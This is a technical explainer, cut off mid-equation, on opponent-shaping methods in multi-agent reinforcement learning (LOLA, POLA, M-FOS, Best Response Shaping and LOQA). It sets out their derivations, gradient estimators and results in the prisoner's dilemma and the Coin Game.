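# Opponent shaping through learned values: Best Response Shaping, LOQA and Advantage Alignment

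## What is opponent shaping, and what did the first methods cost?

Opponent shaping is a way of training an agent to steer what other agents learn, by accounting for how its own behaviour affects their learning. It applies to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment and each collects its own rewards. Papers in the field call the other agent the "opponent" or the "co-player"; the terms mean the same thing, and neither implies that the agents' interests conflict.

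*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first opponent-shaping method. LOLA differentiates through the opponent's next learning step, which means it computes how a small change in one agent's behaviour would alter the other agent's next update. POLA and M-FOS followed in 2022. In 2024, researchers around Aaron Courville in Montreal developed Best Response Shaping, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which replace the learning step with substitutes that need less computation. The drawbacks they wanted to remove are easiest to see in the two games that all these methods share.

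### The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual rewards in this literature are these, with the agent's own reward first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. In a single round, each player therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect they get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. A game is a social dilemma when each player's self-interested choice leaves everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would.

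Repetition changes the incentives because players can react to each other. The best-known reactive strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the LOLA, POLA and M-FOS experiments, a reward one round later counts for 0.96 of a reward now. With that discount, and with totals scaled so that −1 in every round comes to −1, permanent cooperation against tit-for-tat earns −1. Permanent defection earns −1.92 (0 in the first round, then −2 in every later round), and alternating between the two earns about −1.47. No strategy does better against tit-for-tat than permanent cooperation, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone.

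Reward-maximising learners mostly fail to find this equilibrium. The standard agent in these experiments is the naive learner, which improves its own return while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. In the LOLA experiments, pairs of naive learners ended at −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that a player cooperates after the other has cooperated, and $q$ the probability that it cooperates after the other has defected. For the other player, one act of cooperation costs 1 now and raises the chance of receiving 2 in the next round by $p-q$. With its later moves held fixed, the net gain from cooperating once is

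$$-1 + 2\gamma\,(p-q),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.96. This is positive only if $p-q$ exceeds about 0.52. Tit-for-tat has $p-q=1$. Freshly initialised agents cooperate about half the time whatever has happened, so $p-q$ is near zero and cooperation looks like a pure loss of 1. Both learners therefore cut their cooperation everywhere, including their cooperation after the other has cooperated, and that closes the trap. Keeping $p$ high would pay off only later, once the other player had learned to respond to it, and a naive learner's calculation has no place for that effect. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report that naive learning can find tit-for-tat if it starts close enough to it, but never from near-random policies.

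*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) rejects training agents on their collective reward, because they learn to cooperate constantly, and a constant cooperator earns −3 per round against anyone who defects. The goal is for agents to learn to cooperate only with those who cooperate back, without anyone writing this reciprocal strategy by hand.

The Coin Game poses the same dilemma on a small grid, usually three cells by three. A red and a blue player move around and pick up coins that are also red or blue. Any coin gives the player who takes it +1, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player gets −2. Two players who grab everything get 0 on average, since half of the coins they pick up take 2 points from the other player. Two players who each leave the other's coins alone can reach about a third of a point per step. Cooperation now takes a sequence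 of moves, such as walking past a coin, rather than a single action, and the policy has to be a neural network that takes board positions as input.

Scores per step can't be compared directly across papers that use different versions of the game. Zhao and colleagues place one coin on the board at a time, and two players who reach it together both collect it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant with one red and one blue coin always present and episodes of 16 steps.

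### The terms of reinforcement learning

A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Learning changes its parameters $\theta$. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a memory of one round, a policy is defined by the probabilities of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, five numbers in all. In the Coin Game, $\theta$ holds the weights of a network.

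The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over a game, with later rewards discounted. For agent 1 and a recorded game $\tau$,

$$R^1(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r^1_t .$$

With $\gamma=0.96$ a reward 17 rounds away counts for half. The expected return from a state $s$ is the state's value, $V^1(s)$. If the agent's first action is given too, the expected return is the Q-value:

$$Q^1(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^1(\tau)\mid s_0=s,\;a_0=a\big].$$

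The difference between them is the advantage,

$$A^1(s,a)=Q^1(s,a)-V^1(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average prospect in that state. For an agent that plays at random against another random player in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has an advantage of +0.5 and cooperating one of −0.5. Some of the later methods take the advantage of a pair of actions, the agent's and the opponent's, and write $A^1(s,a,b)$. All these quantities depend on both policies, so the agent's Q-values shift whenever its opponent learns something.

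Nobody can compute the values exactly in a game like the Coin Game, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, fit it by minimising the squared gap between its estimate and what actually followed:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}V(s_T)-V(s_t)\Big)^2 .$$

The last piece of equipment is a way to improve a policy from sampled games alone. The probability of a game is a long product: the chance of the starting state, then at every step the chance of each player's action and the chance of the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with agent 1's own action probabilities contain $\theta^1$. What remains is the REINFORCE estimator:

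$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\mathbb{E}\big[R^1(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Under this formula, an agent plays many games and makes the actions that occurred in high-return games more likely. This requires no model of the environment. In practice, one replaces the return with the advantage, which reduces noise and, if the critic is accurate, leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Agent 1's return also depends on what agent 2 does, so it has a gradient with respect to agent 2's parameters, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, which one can estimate from sampled games in the same way. Opponent shaping relies on gradients of this kind.

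### LOLA

From here on let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ stand for agent 1's expected return over a whole game, as a function of both players' parameters. A naive learner climbs this function in $\theta^1$ and holds $\theta^2$ fixed. A LOLA agent climbs a different function, its return after the opponent has taken one naive learning step of size $\eta$:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

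The opponent's step $\Delta\theta^2$ contains $\theta^1$, because what the opponent finds profitable depends on how agent 1 plays. For a small step, a first-order expansion reduces the LOLA agent's objective to approximately

$$V^1+\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\Delta\theta^2,$$

where $V^1$ and its gradient both refer to the players' current parameters.

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$. The first summand gives the ordinary gradient. The second is a product, and both of its factors depend on $\theta^1$. Foerster and colleagues kept only the part in which the opponent's step varies, on the grounds that this is the part that shapes. (The authors of *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) later put the missing part back and found that it mattered for stability.) With a step size $\delta$ for agent 1, the update is

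$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

The opponent's learning step is already a derivative, and LOLA differentiates it again with respect to $\theta^1$. The resulting second derivative, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, is a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the gradient of any such method into a direct term and a shaping term. The shaping term multiplies the agent's effect on some internal state of the opponent by that state's effect on the agent's return. In LOLA, that state is the opponent's full set of parameters.

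In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's gain from cooperating was $-1+2\gamma(p-q)$, so raising $p$ increases that gain and raising $q$ lowers it. Agent 1 always profits when the opponent cooperates more, so the shaping term pushes $p$ up and $q$ down, towards tit-for-tat. The ordinary gradient pushes both down, so the outcome depends on the size of $\eta$. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, for simple tabular policies with near-random starts and a large enough $\eta$, LOLA always moved the policy towards cooperating exactly when the opponent had cooperated in the previous round.

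Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 per round over 50 training runs, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Lee and colleagues reran the comparison in 2026 and got a similar result, with −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

Without exact gradients, the second derivative has to come from sampled games. The estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\top}\Big].$$

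This estimator is correct on average, but it multiplies two random sums that both get longer as the game goes on, which compounds the noise. With it, the average reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell to −1.17 and the share of tit-for-tat play from 81% to 66%, even though each update used 4,000 parallel games.

The Coin Game results have held up less well. Foerster and colleagues reported that LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues later pointed out that the original code broke every tie in favour of the red player, which they think makes those numbers irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to always defect. But they also changed the estimator, the network and the game length, so the bug may not fully explain the difference.

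A LOLA agent also needs to know its opponent's parameters (or fit a model to the opponent's observed actions), rewards and learning rule. It assumes the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

### POLA and M-FOS

POLA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, repairs a subtler defect. A gradient step depends on how one happens to write the policy down. Two networks can have different weights and yet behave identically in every state, and LOLA will still update them into two different policies. The effect is large. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with tabular policies ended up always cooperating after mutual cooperation, while LOLA agents with neural networks did so only 41% of the time. POLA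 therefore measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. With $L^i=-V^i$ for the loss of agent $i$, agent 1 solves

$$\min_{\theta^{1\prime}}\;L^1\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime}},\pi_{\theta^{2\prime}}\big)+\beta\,D\big(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^{1\prime}}\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the old and the new policy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\theta^{2\prime}$ is the opponent's answer to $\theta^{1\prime}$, found by solving the same kind of problem from its side. Every term refers to policies and none to raw parameters, so agents that behave alike get updates that behave alike, provided that the minimum is unique. LOLA turns out to be the special case with first-order approximations and a penalty on parameter distance. Solving the problem exactly is out of reach, so the practical version approximates it with many small gradient steps. In the Coin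 Game one POLA update took 200 of them, each with three fresh batches of 2,000 games, which comes to 1.2 million games per update.

M-FOS shapes an opponent without using derivatives of the opponent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole game as a single move in a larger game, the meta-game. The state of the meta-game is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last game. A move is the agent's choice of policy for the next game, and the reward is the return from that game. Between moves, the opponent learns by whatever method it uses. A meta-policy, which maps the current state to the agent's next policy, is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm. Because a meta-game lasts for many games (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), the meta-policy can exploit slow changes in the opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High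 Dimensional Games* (2023) describes M-FOS as separating the task of shaping from the task of playing.

The longer view produces a much harsher agent. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and left its opponent with −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. Lee and colleagues reproduced these figures closely. Two M-FOS agents trained together reached −1.01, but only on a schedule that started them against naive learners and gradually introduced the other M-FOS agent. Whether a shaping agent learns to cooperate therefore depends a lot on whom it trains against.

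M-FOS also has a scaling problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy is five numbers, which the meta-policy can take as input and output directly. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so for the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues had to give the meta-policy recordings of past games and have it output a short vector that adjusts the agent's play. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) object to the approach mainly because the meta-game gets harder as the policies in it get larger.

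### The three costs

The methods of 2024 set out to remove three costs, all of which come from differentiating through the opponent's learning.

One problem is the memory needed to differentiate through a learning step. The software has to store the step's computation graph, which includes every intermediate quantity, so that it can work backwards through it. Each further step adds another graph, and the steps have to run one after another, so memory use and running time grow quickly when the opponent's network is large.

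LOLA and related methods are also noisy. Their estimates of second derivatives are correct on average but vary widely from sample to sample. Playing more games per update reduces this variance. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) still lists the variance among LOLA's main limits, along with its assumption about the opponent's learning rule and its restriction to immediate effects.

The remaining limitation is how few learning steps these methods look ahead. LOLA looks one step ahead, and POLA looked two ahead in its main Coin Game experiments. An opponent that trains for longer can reach a policy the agent never considered, and Aghajohari and colleagues showed in *Best Response Shaping* that an opponent optimised against a finished POLA agent exploits it. Making LOLA's single step bigger is a poor solution. According to the conference slides for *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*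 (LOQA), by Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), LOLA needs a high assumed learning rate for one step to represent a meaningful amount of learning, but large steps poorly approximate how neural networks learn.

Looking further ahead also makes the derivatives noisier, because storing more graphs leaves memory for fewer games per batch. Zhao and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in the Coin Game variant where POLA had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions. They used up to four look-ahead steps, and trying more didn't make cooperation more reliable. They suspected this was because memory limits had forced them to use smaller batches.

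## How does Best Response Shaping train an agent against its own best response?

Best Response Shaping leaves out the opponent's learning steps and models only where they lead. An opponent that keeps improving its return against a fixed agent should end up at a best response, the policy that earns it the most against that agent (unless it gets stuck on the way). Aghajohari and colleagues train the agent on what it earns once the opponent has got there. In the notation used for LOLA, the problem has two levels:

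$$\max_{\theta^1}\;V^1\big(\theta^1,\theta^{2*}(\theta^1)\big),\qquad \theta^{2*}(\theta^1)=\arg\max_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

In the inner problem, the opponent maximises its return against the agent. The solution, $\theta^{2*}$, changes with the agent's parameters, $\theta^1$, and the outer problem is to choose $\theta^1$ while accounting for that change. LOLA's objective has the same form, but it replaces $\theta^{2*}$ with the opponent's parameters after a single gradient step.

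### Where a short look-ahead goes wrong

Suppose an opponent cooperates 99% of the time, but the agent's policy has drifted so far from tit-for-tat that the opponent would gain 1 point by defecting. If the opponent's probability $p$ of cooperating is a sigmoid function of one parameter, a gradient step changes that parameter by the step size times $p(1-p)$ times the gain. With a step size of 1, the parameter falls by 0.0099, which lowers the probability of cooperating by about 0.0001. LOLA's look-ahead therefore predicts that the opponent will still cooperate 98.99% of the time, which gives the agent almost no reason to repair its policy, but an opponent that keeps training will eventually defect every time.

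In POLA, Zhao and colleagues also penalize the imagined opponent for large policy changes, so an exploit far from the opponent's current policy again has little effect on the agent's update.

### The detective

Aghajohari and colleagues train one network, which they call the detective, to play a best response to whichever agent it faces. This avoids training a new opponent to convergence after every update of the agent. The detective needs some description of the agent's policy as an input, because without one it could learn only a single response for all agents.

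The detective learns to maximize its own return through standard reinforcement learning. It plays against earlier versions of the agent from a replay buffer, which holds the last 512 versions in the Coin Game, with random noise of variance 0.01 added to their parameters before each game. This variety matters because training the agent requires information about how the best response would change if the agent's policy were slightly different. A detective trained only against the current agent might play perfectly against it without providing that information.

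One could describe the agent by listing its weights, but that would bring back M-FOS's scaling problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the five cooperation probabilities would do. The Coin Game has far too many states for such a list, so the detective gets information about the current state only. From that state, the software plays out short continuations of the game between the agent and a player who moves at random. For each first move $b$ open to the detective, it estimates the return that follows:

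$$\delta_b(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r^2_k\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;b_0=b,\;\text{later moves random}\Big].$$

Aghajohari and colleagues call this mechanism "question answering". In the Coin Game they used 16 samples of $m=4$ steps, the smallest values in a search that went up to 1,024 samples and 16 steps. On a three-by-three board whose edges wrap around, no cell is more than two moves from any other, so four steps are usually enough to show whether the agent retaliates after losing a coin. Larger boards would presumably need longer continuations, which take more compute.

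The detective then combines the estimates $\delta_b$ with the output of a recurrent network, which encodes the history of the game so far. Further layers use both to compute the detective's move probabilities and a value estimate.

### How the agent learns through the detective

The true $\delta_b$ depends on the agent's policy, but the software only has sampled rewards, which are plain numbers without a derivative. A trick from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, gets around this. Let $\ell_k$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's moves up to step $k$ of a continuation. The software multiplies the reward at step $k$ by

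$$\exp\big(\ell_k-\bot(\ell_k)\big),$$

where $\bot$ is an instruction to treat its contents as a constant when differentiating. The exponent is always zero, so the factor equals 1 and the estimate keeps its value. Its derivative, however, is $\nabla\ell_k$, so each reward now contributes $r^2_k\nabla\ell_k$ to the gradient. This is the REINFORCE estimator again, applied to the detective's return.

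For example, suppose in one continuation the detective takes a coin of the agent's colour for +1, and two steps later the agent takes one of the detective's colour, so the detective loses 2. If the agent raises the log-probability of its move by 0.1, the detective's return from this continuation falls by about 0.2, before discounting. The estimated return from stealing also falls, so a competent detective will steal less.

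The agent's own gradient follows from the REINFORCE derivation with one change. Against an ordinary opponent, the opponent's action probabilities drop out because they don't contain $\theta^1$. The detective's probabilities do contain it, through $\delta_b$, so they stay in:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\mathbb{E}\big[R^1\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1(\tau)\sum_t\Big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi_{\theta^1}(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi_{\theta^2}(b_t\mid\pi_{\theta^1},s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

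The term with $a_t$ is the ordinary policy gradient, and the term with $b_t$ is the shaping term. By the chain rule, the latter is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi_{\theta^2}(b_t\mid\pi_{\theta^1},s_t)=\sum_b\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\theta^2}(b_t\mid\cdot)}{\partial\delta_b}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\delta_b(s_t),$$

which multiplies the effect of the estimates on the detective's choice by the effect of the agent's policy on the estimates. Where LOLA needs an entry for every pair of parameters, the agent's influence here runs through one number per possible move. The software stores no learning step and takes no second derivative. Some noise remains, since the formula multiplies a sampled return by a gradient that comes from a few short simulations.

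Aghajohari and colleagues give each term its own Adam optimiser. Adam rescales a gradient by its recent size, so the relative weight of the two terms in the actual update can differ from that in the formula.

The agent needs the shaping term because learning only from its own rewards against the detective can fail, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) proved in *Oracles & Followers*. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with the agent's payoffs altered so that cooperating always earns it 1 more than defecting. Tit-for-tat is still its best policy, because a best-responding opponent then cooperates in every round. But if the opponent always cooperates, the agent never has to punish a defection, so it never gets a reward that reinforces punishing. The agent does meet defections when it explores other policies, but in those games the opponent defects whatever the agent does, and the agent gets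 −3 for punishing and −2 for forgiving. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the agent to stop punishing, which removes the opponent's reason to cooperate.

Best Response Shaping avoids this problem because the random player in the simulated continuations keeps defecting even after the detective has stopped. The agent's punishments therefore still affect $\delta_b$, and the agent gets credit for them through the shaping term.

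### One training iteration

In the Coin Game, an iteration consists of three updates and some bookkeeping:

1. The software draws earlier agents from the buffer, adds noise to their parameters and plays them against the detective. A policy-gradient step then raises the detective's return.
2. The current agent plays the detective and updates with the two-term gradient.
3. The agent plays a copy of itself and updates again. Both players now have the parameters $\theta^1$, so the gradient includes the log-probabilities of both players' moves, $\log\pi_{\theta^1}(a_t\mid s_t)+\log\pi_{\theta^1}(b_t\mid s_t)$. In a symmetric game, this amounts to training on shared rewards.
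4. The current agent goes into the buffer.

The self-play step is separate from the two-level problem, which covers only how an agent performs against an opponent who adapts to it. Two agents trained only on that problem could still do badly against each other.

### An exact search for the short prisoner's dilemma

For the prisoner's dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues replaced the network with a tree search. Their game lasts six rounds without discounting. In each round, the tree branches on the detective's two possible moves, and the agent samples its move from its policy, which gives 64 possible games. The search picks the game with the highest return for the detective, and the agent receives its own return from that same game.

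A few simple strategies illustrate what this rewards. If the agent always cooperates, the detective always defects and the agent gets −18. If it always defects, so does the detective, and the agent gets −12. If it plays tit-for-tat, the detective cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last, when the agent can no longer punish it, so the agent gets −8. A variant of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round does slightly better, at −7, because the detective accepts a loss of 3 to win the agent's cooperation. Two agents playing this variant would defect against each other for the whole game and get −12 each, which is a reason for the self-play update.

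The agent learns through the search with REINFORCE, but the sum must include the log-probabilities of all its sampled moves. If the agent makes one move at each branching point, it makes 63 moves, and only six lie on the path that the search picks. The other 57 still matter because they determined what the detective would have earned on other paths, and therefore which path it took. Gerstgrasser and Parkes's example fails because this kind of information is missing.

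The search is exact only for agents that don't randomise. It picks a path after the agent's random choices are drawn, so against a policy that randomises, the detective does better than a real opponent could.

### Stackelberg leaders and the Good Shepherd

Game theorists call the two-level problem a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower, who knows that strategy, plays a best response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes give tit-for-tat as an example of such a commitment. They distinguish Stackelberg methods from opponent shaping methods like LOLA and M-FOS, which let the other agent learn only "a little bit" between updates because they are designed to predict and exploit its learning. Stackelberg methods instead search for strategies that remain effective however much the other agents adapt. By that standard, Best Response Shaping is a Stackelberg method, apart from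 its self-play step. A Stackelberg leader has a follower by definition, but in the Coin Game both players may have trained as leaders.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes had also built a method similar to the detective. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the leader first shows what it would do at the start of a game, after a cooperation and after a defection. The follower, which has already trained against randomly drawn leaders, receives these three answers as extra input. Because the answers count as moves in the leader's game, ordinary reinforcement learning can again train them using the reward from the match that follows. The method relies on a few fixed queries whose answers fully describe the leader's effect on the follower. The detective's simulations instead start from the current state, so Aghajohari and colleagues can use them in the Coin Game, where no short list of queries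 would be enough.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) let the co-player actually learn. In their matrix games, the co-player starts from random parameters and takes 50 gradient steps against a fixed agent. Then the agent makes one update, and the cycle repeats 10,000 times. In one version, the agent differentiates through the whole learning path, so it has LOLA's memory problem over 50 steps instead of one. The other version needs no derivatives. It tries 256 slightly perturbed copies of the agent and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well. Gerstgrasser and Parkes report that this took 1.28 billion environment steps, while their own method reached about the same performance in around 50,000.

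The Good Shepherd also has a different objective. It maximises the sum of the agent's returns over the co-player's learning, $\sum_k V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2_k)$, where $\theta^2_k$ are the co-player's parameters after $k$ steps, while Best Response Shaping counts only the return at the end of that learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show in a small coordination game that rewarding the leader while the follower learns can make the leader miss the better outcome, if the follower takes long to learn the response that leads there. They accept that the sum is a valid target when followers need time to adapt. Balaguer and colleagues had such followers in mind, and tested The Good Shepherd on people in a resource-sharing game. In Best Response Shaping, however, the detective adapts at once, so training doesn't penalise a policy that would earn the agent low returns while real opponents slowly adapted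 to it.

### Limits, and what LOQA kept

Training with a detective also requires information about the opponent. Lee and colleagues list Best Response Shaping among the methods that need this information at every policy update. The training software needs access to the opponent's rewards and must be able to restart the game from any state to run the simulations. The finished agent plays without the detective, so it needs neither.

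Aghajohari and colleagues developed Best Response Shaping for two players and say that extending it to more players is non-trivial. One could treat all the opponents as a single combined detective, but the researchers haven't studied the effects of that assumption.

The detective is also limited by the range of agents it has trained against. The buffer of past agents is a stand-in for a properly diverse set. Removing both the buffer and the noise made results in the Coin Game more variable but hardly worse on average, so there is little sign that a lack of diversity limited performance there. Best Response Shaping warns that more complex games may need more diversity. This seems a serious concern, because if the agent earns more from policies that the detective answers badly, its updates will push it towards them.

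A month later, Aghajohari and colleagues described LOQA as "strongly inspired by" Best Response Shaping. Like Best Response Shaping, LOQA uses DiCE to make the opponent's returns differentiable, and its gradient has the same kind of additional log-probability term for the opponent's moves. It also keeps self-play and the buffer of past agents, but the agent itself now trains against those past agents. LOQA replaces the detective and its simulated continuations with the assumption that the opponent favours moves with high Q-values, and it estimates how the agent affects those values from the games the two have already played.

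## How does LOQA influence an opponent through its Q-values?

Where Best Response Shaping trains a whole network to imitate the opponent, LOQA uses one formula. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

$$\pi^2(b\mid s)\approx\frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

The function on the right is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 and gives larger numbers higher probabilities. In their conference slides, Aghajohari and colleagues use an opponent with four actions worth 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.2. The softmax gives the second action a probability of 63%. If that action's value drops to 1.5, its probability falls to 51% and the other three become more likely.

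The opponent's Q-values depend on how the agent responds. When the agent changes its own policy, it changes those values and therefore the opponent's modelled policy.

### What the softmax stands for

The slides present the softmax as an approximation of the policy the opponent will have after some optimisation. An opponent that learns from its returns will drift towards actions with high Q-values, and the softmax is a rough guess at the policy it will reach. This interpretation makes more sense for a shaping method than treating the softmax as the opponent's current policy, which would often be wrong because a freshly initialised opponent acts at random whatever its Q-values are.

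Unlike the detective, this modelled opponent makes mistakes. A softmax is the best policy for a player who maximises its expected return plus a bonus for acting randomly. The temperature sets the size of the bonus, and LOQA fixes it at 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects such players to the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player uses a softmax, at a fixed temperature, over the Q-values that the players' policies together produce.

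### Two random players in the prisoner's dilemma

Aghajohari and colleagues explain the idea with two players who both start by choosing at random. If the agent begins to defect more often after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, who will learn to do it less. The agent can also make cooperation more valuable to the opponent by cooperating more often after the opponent cooperates.

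If the opponent's later moves stay random, the gap between its Q-values for cooperating and defecting is the gain from cooperating once, $-1+2\gamma(p-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are again the agent's probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. At the start $p=q=0.5$, so defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, and the softmax gives the opponent a 27% probability of cooperating. If the agent lowers $q$ to 0.4 and $\gamma=0.96$, the opponent's value of defecting falls by 0.19 and its modelled probability of cooperating rises to 31%. Against full tit-for-tat ($p=1$, $q=0$), cooperating is worth 0.92 more than defecting, and the probability reaches about 72%. The agent gains 2 points every time the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, so it has a reason to move towards tit-for-tat.

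### The update, step by step

The agent and the opponent first play a batch of games (2,048 in the prisoner's dilemma). Two critics, one for each player, then learn that player's Q-values from these games. Each critic adjusts its estimate for the current step towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

For every step $t$, the software then estimates the Q-value of the action the opponent took by adding up the rewards the opponent went on to collect:

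$$\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r^2_k .$$

Aghajohari and colleagues use only the game already played, instead of averaging over many continuations from $s_t$. Unlike the detective, LOQA therefore doesn't need a simulator that can restart from any state.

This estimate is a plain number, but the agent's later moves influenced it. The REINFORCE estimator gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r^2_k\sum_{t<j\le k}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_j\mid s_j)\Big].$$

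The agent's move at step $t$ is missing because the players move at the same time, so that move can't be a response to $b_t$. The formula in the LOQA paper has $j<k$ instead of $j\le k$. Taken literally, that would give the agent no credit for the loss it inflicts by retaliating in the next round, as tit-for-tat does. It is probably a misprint, since the estimator the algorithm uses includes the agent's move from the same round as each reward.

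Next, the estimate goes into the softmax, beside the critic's values for the actions the opponent didn't take. Write $x$ for the estimate $\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)$ and $S$ for the sum of $\exp Q^2(s_t,b')$ over the untaken actions. The modelled policy is then

$$\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\frac{e^x}{e^x+S}.$$

Finally, the logarithm of this modelled policy joins the logarithm of the agent's own policy in an ordinary actor-critic update, which is a policy gradient that uses a critic's advantages:

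$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}A^1(s_t,a_t,b_t)\,\Big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

As in Best Response Shaping, the first term is the ordinary policy gradient and the second is the shaping term. When the opponent's action turned out well for the agent, $A^1$ is positive and the update raises the opponent's return from that action; when it turned out badly, the update lowers that return. The agent can change this return only through its later moves, so it learns to reward actions that help it and punish those that hurt it.

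The second critic needs the opponent's rewards. Aghajohari and colleagues assume access to the opponent's true Q-values and say that the agent could use its own estimate instead, but learning that estimate also requires the rewards. Their slides list this requirement as an unsolved problem, and Lee and colleagues group LOQA with Best Response Shaping on this point.

### DiCE and the noise in the gradient

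Foerster and colleagues designed DiCE, which made the detective's simulated returns differentiable, to estimate the second derivatives used in methods like LOLA. The usual way to get a gradient from sampled games is to differentiate a surrogate loss, an expression whose derivative is that gradient. Differentiating the surrogate again can give the wrong second derivative, because the surrogate treats sampled rewards as constants. In a one-parameter example, the surrogate gives −2 when the true second derivative is −4.

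LOQA takes only first derivatives, but it places the return inside a softmax, so it needs the return's value as well as its gradient. A surrogate loss has the right gradient but generally the wrong value. DiCE provides both because its factor equals 1 when evaluated, and differentiating it gives the gradients of the log-probabilities. In the notes to their code, Aghajohari and colleagues call DiCE "an engineering trick" and point out that all the same terms could be written as expectations by hand.

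The resulting gradient is correct on average but noisy. It multiplies each of the opponent's rewards by a sum over all the moves the agent has made since step $t$, most of which may have had nothing to do with that reward. Aghajohari and colleagues found that LOQA performed worse with this plain estimator and switched to an improved version. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, had noted that DiCE could not make use of a critic, the standard remedy for noise in reinforcement learning. They rewrote each reward as a difference between two successive returns, $r_t=R_t-\gamma R_{t+1}$, and regrouped the sum so that each move is paired with the return that follows it. An advantage can then replace that return. For the gradient LOQA needs, this gives

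$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t)\approx\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}A^2_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_k\mid s_k),$$

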